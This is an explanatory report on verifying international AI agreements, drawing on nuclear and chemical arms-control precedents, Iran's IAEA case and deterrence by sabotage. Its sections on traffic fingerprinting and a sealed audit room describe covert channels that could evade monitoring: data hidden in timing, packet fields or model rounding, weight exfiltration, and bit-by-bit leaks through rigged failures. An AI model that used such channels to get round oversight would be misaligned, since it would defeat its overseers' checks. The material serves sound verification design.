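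In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and near Semipalatinsk in September. In 1990 they signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that allowed both seismic measurements and measurements by equipment placed near the bomb. The treaty took effect that December. Equipment that close can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb's design, so the protocol let the host country block them. The experiment probably helped the two governments agree on details, but they were already willing to negotiate and had opened talks on testing in 1987.

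The Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from many countries, began meeting in Geneva in 1976, long before a treaty was in sight. In 1984, 1991 and 1995, it ran worldwide trials in which stations exchanged their data. When governments negotiated the test-ban treaty of 1996, they could adopt a monitoring system whose main ideas the group had already tried out.

Daley takes this as evidence that testing can come before political agreement, but warns that two decades would be too long for AI. He wants laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists to run short cycles of tests on what each system detects, what it leaks and how fast it gives warning. They could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Panda and McKeon also advise doing the technical work before the politics look promising, and propose an expert exchange on verification.

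### Monitoring traffic without a jointly trusted chip

Baker and colleagues' six-layer scheme includes network taps and computers that both sides would vet before letting them handle secret data. This raises the same problem as the warhead detector but makes it harder, because the detector makes one simple comparison, while a computer that re-runs AI training needs some of the most complex chips ever made. A survey by Ilhan and others, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, found no single technique that could sufficiently assure a buyer that a capable government had not tampered with a chip.

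The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed to fingerprint a data centre's traffic avoids this requirement. Each side relies only on its own processors, and both sides can inspect the glass parts that connect the processors. The most important part is a passive splitter, made of optical fibres fused so that light divides between two paths. It contains no electronics to sabotage.

The inspectors' processor receives the traffic and calculates hashes, short numbers that identify data without revealing it. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends out. The operator calculates the same hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving.

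The inspectors' processor might still hide a message in the timing or light waves of its signal. To prevent this, the operator resends the hashes with fresh equipment at a different pace. The operator could alter the hashes in the process, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the inspectors' processor.

A sender could hide messages in the data centre's ordinary traffic using the numbers in each packet that it can choose freely, so the device replaces those numbers with random ones. Neither side may choose the random numbers, so the two sides generate them with a digital coin flip. Each side first commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

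Hashes can reveal secrets too if the hashed data is very short. Language models choose tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, inspectors could hash every possible token in advance and look up which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

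A bigger weakness is that an operator can hide data in the model's own answers, using the rounding differences that inspectors have to tolerate to encode about 0.1 bits in each token. A site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a two-terabyte file of model weights in less than five days. Re-running the work exactly, including every rounding error, would close this gap.

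### A sealed room for checking the evidence

In Cankaya's proposal, taps collect hashes in much the same way, and computers check the data behind them in a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre:

1. The inspectors choose some hashes at random and send their choice into the room through a one-way optical link.
2. The operator supplies the matching data, a record of what it was, and whatever is needed to repeat the work, including the model's weights.
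3. At least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and re-run the work.
4. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides see it.

The computers that make the comparisons can be small and simple, but re-running a large model takes powerful chips that nobody can fully trust. A simple computer would therefore give these chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so that a sabotaged chip could not simply copy that answer.

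If the three computers disagree, they produce no verdict, and the parties have to investigate. A device rigged to fail whenever a secret bit is a one could leak information one bit at a time. The parties would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

The room needs much stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the data centre. The inspectors' programmable computers in the room handle weights and customers' data, and Cankaya thinks that even a few leaked bits could matter. Elsewhere in the data centre, an operator who can smuggle out only a few bits cannot make much use of hidden work. The room might hold only three racks, which makes the stricter protection more practical.

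The proposal also suits inference better than training. During inference, a few hundred chips can work as a separate group whose outside links carry mostly requests and answers. Chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround a much larger group, perhaps the whole cluster, or handle far faster connections.

Cryptography might one day replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove that a computation gave a certain result without showing the secret data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the chip could run the model on those tokens in under half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Checking only a random sample of computations would make this more practical, since 300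 such proofs would take one chip less than three days. However, the proofs do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and current systems reveal the model's general design.

### What engineers have built

Many of the parts needed for inspections that protect secrets already exist. Optical splitters are a standard product, and the German stock exchange uses 60 specialised devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. AI chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Nobody has combined the parts into a system that has held up against a government's attacks.

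| Part | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and network taps | In commercial use, but not against hostile governments |
| Removal of hidden messages from traffic | Research version on a programmable switch; no version with fixed circuits |
| Complete traffic-fingerprinting device | Software simulation only |
| Exact re-running of AI work | Demonstrated for a model with 4 billion weights |
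| Zero-knowledge proofs | Demonstrated for a model with 13 billion weights |
| Sealed audit room | Design only, though nuclear experts have built simpler equivalents |

The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit connection, but Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to reach full speed. Cankaya calls his proposal a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Open problems include how to supply the sealed room with power without creating a hidden channel, and how to tell a deliberate violation from a technical fault.

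### Does fear of spying make agreement impossible?

Daley's *Proving the Negative* builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and argues that fear of spying and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. Better technology can speed up this cycle, because software that is good at finding forbidden training runs is also good at extracting secrets from permitted data.

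The numerical example shows when Daley is right about technology. With inspections that revealed less, agreement was possible anywhere between 60 and 70 per cent detection. Suppose AI analysis raises what satellites and spies can detect from 20 to 30 per cent, but also doubles the value of what inspections reveal, from 30 to 60. The safe limit falls from 70 to 55 per cent, below the 60 per cent minimum, and the agreement fails. If the value rises only to 40, the limit is 67.5 per cent and the agreement survives. Better monitoring therefore does harm only when it increases leakage much faster than detection.

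Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War closely fits the pattern. Inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security service that had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. When Iraq obstructed the inspections, senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons and demanded more access, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war.

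But the INF negotiators escaped the cycle. They accepted more doubt in return for fewer risks, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. Neither side had made the inspections part of a plan to overthrow the other's government, whereas Iraq had good reason to fear such a plan. Daley's cycle is therefore a danger but not inevitable, because it depends on how hostile the parties are and how much doubt each government will accept.

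It also depends on whether inspectors can get more evidence without learning more secrets. Ben Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If the sealed room worked as designed, going from 300 checks to 3,000 would make violations much harder to hide while revealing only 2,700 more short verdicts. In the numerical example, c would then be close to zero.

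Daley says an inspection system that protects secrets needs "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

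Small leaks can also add up. In one method Cankaya describes, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits, but a thousand well-chosen questions could reveal 2,000. Even the number of hashes arriving each hour could show when a data centre is busy, unless the operator adds dummy traffic. A rival could combine such clues with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and store them until better software can interpret them.

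Daley therefore wants experts to test how much a system leaks when inspectors question it repeatedly and combine the answers with other data. He also wants limits on how long inspectors may keep what they collect. To make it harder for opponents to exploit doubt, a panel that both sides trust would test ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance. It would publish its conclusions and their margins of error, but not the methods. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it.

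## Who inspects, who judges a breach and what follows

In the nuclear system, technical staff gather evidence through inspections, and governments decide whether it shows a breach and what to do about it. An AI agreement would probably divide the work the same way, but governments would have much less time to decide.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks the procedure in the IAEA's statute into steps. Inspectors report a breach to the agency's director general, who forwards the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can take its steps together or one at a time, so it can find a state in non-compliance and delay reporting it.

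The IAEA's Board represents 35 governments. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two years (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

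The United States and the Soviet Union settled their disputes without an outside judge. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, created a joint commission of diplomats, military officers and technical experts. It usually met several times a year, and either side could call a special session. Its proceedings were confidential, and both sides had to agree to every decision. Wasil and colleagues report that this commission and other diplomatic channels resolved the disputes under that treaty. Confidential talks let a government explain an odd finding or correct a mistake without a public admission.

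But the accused party can block any conclusion, and the system stops working if one side stays away. Under New START, a similar commission had not met since October 2021 when Russia halted inspections in August 2022. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance, for the first time under that treaty. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's weapons limits, but neither could inspect the other.

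A joint commission is the more realistic precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because both countries are permanent members of the Security Council and each could veto any sanctions against itself.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran has been through every stage of the nuclear procedure. After an exile group exposed its secret work in 2002, IAEA inspectors found violations. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. UN sanctions and years of negotiation led to a deal in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted extensive monitoring and limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions.

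The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. President Trump's administration argued that the deal did too little to restrict the nuclear programme and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran continued to comply at first after the withdrawal, as IAEA reports confirmed, and reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

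A separate dispute concerned nuclear material at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully on this matter amounted to non-compliance. According to the UK government (2026), the Board had deliberated for years and still put off reporting the case to the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States later joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

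In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November the agency had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025). Meanwhile, six earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran came back into force, as the British ambassador told the Board (Kitsell 2025). Under the 2015 deal, once a party complained of a serious breach, the old resolutions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. This reversed the usual effect of a veto, since any permanent member could bring the resolutions back by vetoing their continued suspension.

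A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Russia and China can both veto new sanctions (The Express Tribune, 2026).

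By November 2026 the IAEA still had no access to the bombed sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the uranium stock at 440.9 kilograms, enriched up to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had been unable to verify it for 17 months. They did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had told them about the plant in June 2025, but they had to cancel their first visit because the bombing started on the day it was planned. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

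At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran had told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Its ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. The IAEA says it is ready to return at short notice and has suggested that Iran restore access gradually.

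Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors does not depend on whether its complaint is fair. But a government that expects more bombing has a reason to hide whatever survived, and accurate inspection reports could help an attacker choose targets. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of material it had already enriched.

### Who carries out inspections

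*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, compares who carries out inspections under different treaties, using a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. In multilateral treaties, an international body provides the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. The treaty may create this body or give the task to an existing one.

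The difference is partly due to the number of countries involved. Two countries can easily arrange to inspect each other, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention form more than 18,000 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also think findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

International inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties do. They can invest in permanent equipment, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals or the test-ban treaty's sensor network. All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a multilateral AI treaty to protect national technical means too, which would be new for a multilateral treaty.

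These figures show what negotiators agreed to, not which arrangements worked best. Based on these figures, a treaty with many members would probably need an international inspectorate, but if only the United States and China took part, the usual practice would be for each to inspect the other.

### Why nobody has used challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members an unusually strong right to act on a suspicion. Under its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the border. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive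 or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

No member had used this right by 2021, according to *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (Masterson, 2021). Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have only held exercises, such as one at a chemical plant in Bangkok in 2011. The Executive Council's agenda for July 2025 still included a report on the inspectors' readiness (OPCW, 2025).

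The civil war in Syria shows why states hold back from requesting inspections. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that states seem to have feared the political risks, and that a failed inspection could have damaged the inspection mechanism. In 2013 the Executive Council went further than the treaty and told inspectors to visit any site that a member linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the OPCW's head thought the visit unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such a visit, yet no member asked for one.

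The rules also put the accuser at risk. After a challenge inspection, the Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and if so, can make it share the cost. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused can claim innocence. Even a clear finding may have no consequences. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand inspections when a violator has a great power as its patron. Russia, Syria's patron, used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks.

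The OPCW instead sent fact-finding missions with Syria's consent. These got inspectors into the country, but the treaty's members had not negotiated rules for them, which made it easier for Syria and Russia to attack their methods and conclusions. Masterson suspects that Syria may also have thought it could keep some weapons at little risk because challenge inspections had no precedent. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018.

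States are more willing to ask questions. Under the same article, a member can request a written clarification, which the other state must provide within ten days. According to a statement by Ukraine (2026), several states used this procedure in 2026 to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

### A proposed inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI instead of giving the job to the IAEA. It would work with industry as the OPCW does, and rely on continuous monitoring like the test-ban organisation. Their design has three layers:

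- A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and other sites when the network found an anomaly or a member asked.
- Some anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

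The automatic trigger addresses the main weakness of the chemical treaty, but it depends on false alarms being rare. If the day-long power test that Kimpson and colleagues simulated ran at all 99 data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue, its false alarms would cause about 36 unnecessary inspections a year. An inspectorate could probably manage this number, and governments would take less offence at each inspection if inspections were frequent. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, but they could do so before any country was under suspicion.

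An inspection trigger is also only as reliable as its data. A government that intended to cheat could withhold or falsify its electricity records, and companies could stop volunteering readings. Missing data would therefore have to trigger an inspection too.

AI inspectors would be harder to recruit than nuclear or chemical inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million. Hiring a hundred such engineers would cost 50 to 300 million dollars a year. The upper figure is about twice the IAEA's entire verification budget in 2022. Governments could afford this, and not every inspector would need these skills, since many would be checking seals and serial numbers. But the experts would probably come from the companies under inspection and might want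 to return to them. The OPCW loses experienced people because it limits most staff to seven years, but an AI inspectorate could avoid that rule.

The inspectorate would also have to update its methods often. The procedures the OPCW adopted in 1997 still largely work, because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. If every new procedure needed the consent of all members, many would be out of date before inspectors could use them. The treaty could set the inspectors' powers and let technical staff revise the methods within those limits.

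### How much time there is to respond

The time left before a forbidden AI training run ends corresponds to the time needed to make bomb parts. The table compares both periods with the time governments have taken, or may take, to respond.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Turning highly enriched uranium compounds into bomb parts | 1–3 weeks |
| Turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts | 3–12 months |
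| Training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100s | 29 days |
| The same run on 1 million H100s | 7 hours |
| Copying a two-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit connection | Less than 3 minutes |
| Clarification through the chemical treaty's Executive Council | Up to 12 days |
| Referral of Iran after the finding of 2005 | 5 months |
| Referral of Iran after the finding of 2025 | 15 months |

A state that wants a nuclear bomb must first obtain highly enriched uranium, which usually takes years. After Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed, governments took more than three years to bring the case to the Security Council, and Iran did not build a bomb in that time. A country that already has the chips could start a forbidden AI training run on the day it decides to. AI is not faster in every case, because a state that already has the uranium may be able to turn it into bomb parts in less time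 than a month-long training run.

A trained model is also harder to contain than nuclear material. Inspectors can still look for Iran's missing uranium, but finding one copy of a model's weights does not remove the others. A judgement made after the training run may justify punishment, but it cannot undo the run.

Inspectors therefore need to check training while it is under way. A day-long power test would catch most disguised runs, and a 29-day run would be only about 3 per cent complete by then. That is too slow for the largest sites, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than five hours. Operators of such sites would have to declare large runs before starting them, and monitors would have to react to undeclared work within minutes.

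Governments would also need to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. For example, an operator might have to pause the suspicious work within an hour and keep the weights on site. Inspectors would re-run part of the work within a day, and a joint commission would meet if they could not explain what they found. Pausing a lawful training run does little damage, because the developer can resume from the last saved copy of the weights. Pausing inference does more damage because customers lose their service, so inspectors should stop as few chips as possible.

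Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, because a government could abuse tools that both monitor chips and shut them down. But approval takes time, and a violator's ally could withhold it. A treaty could avoid this by making a shutdown automatic for the first few days and requiring approval to extend it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless enough governments vote to stop it. The Iran nuclear deal applied the same kind of rule to the return of sanctions.

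A government determined to cheat would ignore the order to pause. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that other parties can presume the refusal hides a more serious violation, as they do in the nuclear system. With a refusal, other governments would at least know within hours that something was wrong, instead of arguing for weeks about ambiguous power readings.

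### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Detecting a violation is of little use if governments can't stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter one another without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A state that feared a rival's attempt to build superintelligence would sabotage the project. Since each side would expect this, neither would try to build such a system alone.

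The threatened attacks could begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They say states already have the means and motive to disrupt AI projects, and that a well-managed system of deterrence could prevent escalation, as analysts hoped nuclear deterrence would.

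The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A nuclear power can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, but sabotage of an AI project has to succeed before the rival finishes the model and copies the weights. A state that relied on sabotage would need to know where the project was, how far along it was and how to disrupt it. It would therefore face the same detection problems as a treaty inspectorate, but without inspectors on site.

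*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other conditions for deterrence. States must agree on, or at least understand, which activities would provoke an attack, and they must be able to observe those activities. The threat is credible only if a government has the ability and the will to carry it out. AI companies would also need security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing model weights, yet weak enough for a rival government to monitor and sabotage their projects. Better security, which most people want for other reasons, could therefore undermine deterrence.

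*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this objection further, arguing that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. A saboteur might also have to attack repeatedly. A developer that noticed a corrupted training run could restore an earlier copy of the weights and lose only the work done since, unless the attack had also damaged the chips.

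Supporters can reply that large training runs may be fairly easy to disrupt, and that even repeated delays could make a secret bid for dominance unattractive. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence has an advantage over an arms race because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up. States could also threaten sabotage even when their relations were too hostile for a treaty.

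But each state would then decide for itself whether another had committed a breach. Inspectors can respond to an unusual power reading by asking questions, while a government that thought it had only days to act might attack. Iran had no nuclear weapons when it was struck. The United States and China both have them, so if one bombed the other's data centre, it could start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

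States could combine deterrence with agreed monitoring, which would let a suspected government show that its data centre was not doing forbidden work and so reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Monitoring would also give a rival better information about where to strike. Iran already cites this risk as a reason for caution. In November 2026, Associated Press reported that Iran had complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme, and had stressed that the agency must keep the information it holds confidential.

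## Divided politics: who joins, who ratifies and who stays

Inspections and penalties work only while governments take part in an agreement. Getting governments to take part in nuclear arms control has become harder because there are more rival powers to satisfy and politics inside democracies has grown more divided. AI diplomacy is also spread across several overlapping forums, none of which has won commitments from all the countries and companies that matter.

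### From two nuclear rivals to three

The last legal limits on American and Russian nuclear forces ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty had allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Its inspections had stopped years earlier, so American officials could only estimate that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit slightly at times in 2024, in a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

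In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia says it will respect the limits for as long as the United States does.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as the two main obstacles to extending the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL (2026) reports. China's arsenal could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2035, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping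 nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. But China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage", saying the United States and Russia had to cut their much larger arsenals first.

Simple arithmetic shows why a third power makes limits harder to set. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers. With three, each may want as many weapons as the other two combined, in case they act together. If the arsenals are a, b and c, this requires

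a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b

Adding the three conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if nobody has any weapons. Governments need not insist on matching both rivals combined, but the more they fear having to fight both at once, the less they will like a limit that only equals each rival's.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin discussed nuclear arms on 19 November 2026 in the first three-way talks between the leaders of their countries. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) says the meeting might be a turning point or a "quickly forgotten photo op".

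AI is still closer to a contest between two powers, the United States and China. An agreement between them would avoid the three-way problem for now, although Daley notes that it would also depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. The imbalance between the United States and China could be a bigger problem. If China applied its nuclear principle to AI, the United States would have to accept limits first, because it has about five times as much computing capacity.

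### A treaty that 191 members cannot update

The NPT has a different problem because its members make decisions by consensus at their review conferences, which they hold about every five years to assess how well the treaty is working. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row, which had never happened before, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, had put forward four drafts (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

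The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States insisted on mentioning, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Viet then asked members to agree at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

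The failure did not change any country's legal obligations. The NPT remains in force, and inspectors get their powers from each country's safeguards agreement, not from conference documents. The treaty can survive years of deadlock because the technology it covers changes slowly. The amount of plutonium in a bomb, for example, is much the same as it was in 1970.

An AI treaty could not wait so long, because its compute thresholds would become outdated as algorithms improved. If all 191 members had to approve each new threshold, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, only about 15 per cent of proposals would pass. The parties would therefore need to let a smaller council or a majority revise the thresholds, and to settle this at the start, while they still agreed about the treaty's purpose.

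### What makes verification strong

In *Trust but Quantify*, a study at Uppsala University in Sweden, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested the intuition that governments would demand the strictest checks on the most dangerous weapons. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100.

The score combines six features. Wan and colleagues gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover (1.5 each). They gave less weight to the independence of the inspectors and the rules on national technical means.

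| Agreement | Parties | Verification score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START (2010) | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | United States and Soviet Union | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran and six powers | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | Many states | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.8 |
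| Antarctic Treaty | Many states | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger has some influence, but with large exceptions. The treaty banning biological weapons, which can kill on a huge scale, scores near the bottom. Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, scores above the average for high-risk weapons.

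Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the results better. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason to demand strict checks and equal power to obtain them. Treaties with many members have weaker verification even when the weapons are just as dangerous.

This interpretation is plausible, but the scores cannot confirm it because none of the six features measures symmetry. The Iran deal even counts against it, since the deal ranks fourth although Iran was far weaker than the six powers. Iran accepted close monitoring because it wanted relief from sanctions, so strong pressure on one side can also produce strict verification. The scores also cover only what negotiators wrote, so New START comes second although its inspections had stopped years before it expired.

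For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and agreed triggers for further checks more readily than deep access to systems and training data. They also find that risk-based rules work best when they prioritise both access and triggers, so the kind of agreement they consider feasible would have the triggers but lack the access. The main rivals' political positions are also less symmetrical than they were in the Cold War. The United States has more secrets to lose by opening its data centres, while China would have to worry that a limit would keep it in second place.

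### "Adequate" verification as a political judgement

Even when rivals want an agreement, their politicians can disagree about how much checking is enough. Gallagher (1990) argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that judging whether others are cooperating is itself a political problem. In her account, governments agree on verification when the most important people at home and abroad want the treaty and think they can check it at a tolerable cost.

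Science could not settle the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments record 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. They would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test with three visits and a 55 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors, but some doubt would remain with either number.

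The American and Soviet governments also disagreed about what inspections were for. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the Americans thought promises to disarm were empty without adequate control, while the Soviets thought checking military activities without disarmament amounted to spying. Soviet officials could therefore see each extra visit as a concession to American intelligence, and their refusals could look to American officials like a sign of bad intentions.

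Gallagher blames such failures partly on the adversarial design of verification, which tempts each side to cheat or spy, and partly on people who do not want arms control and exaggerate its technical problems. Daley takes an example from her later history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised the difficulty of muffling an explosion and the consequences of being caught.

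The two kinds of critic differ in whether they would support the treaty if engineers solved the verification problem. The Reagan administration announced that a complete test ban was not an American priority, even if officials could verify it satisfactorily. In 1999 the Senate defeated the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, as the Heritage Foundation's *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty* notes. The foundation objects that the treaty would restrict the country's ability to test and modernise its weapons, which better seismometers would not change.

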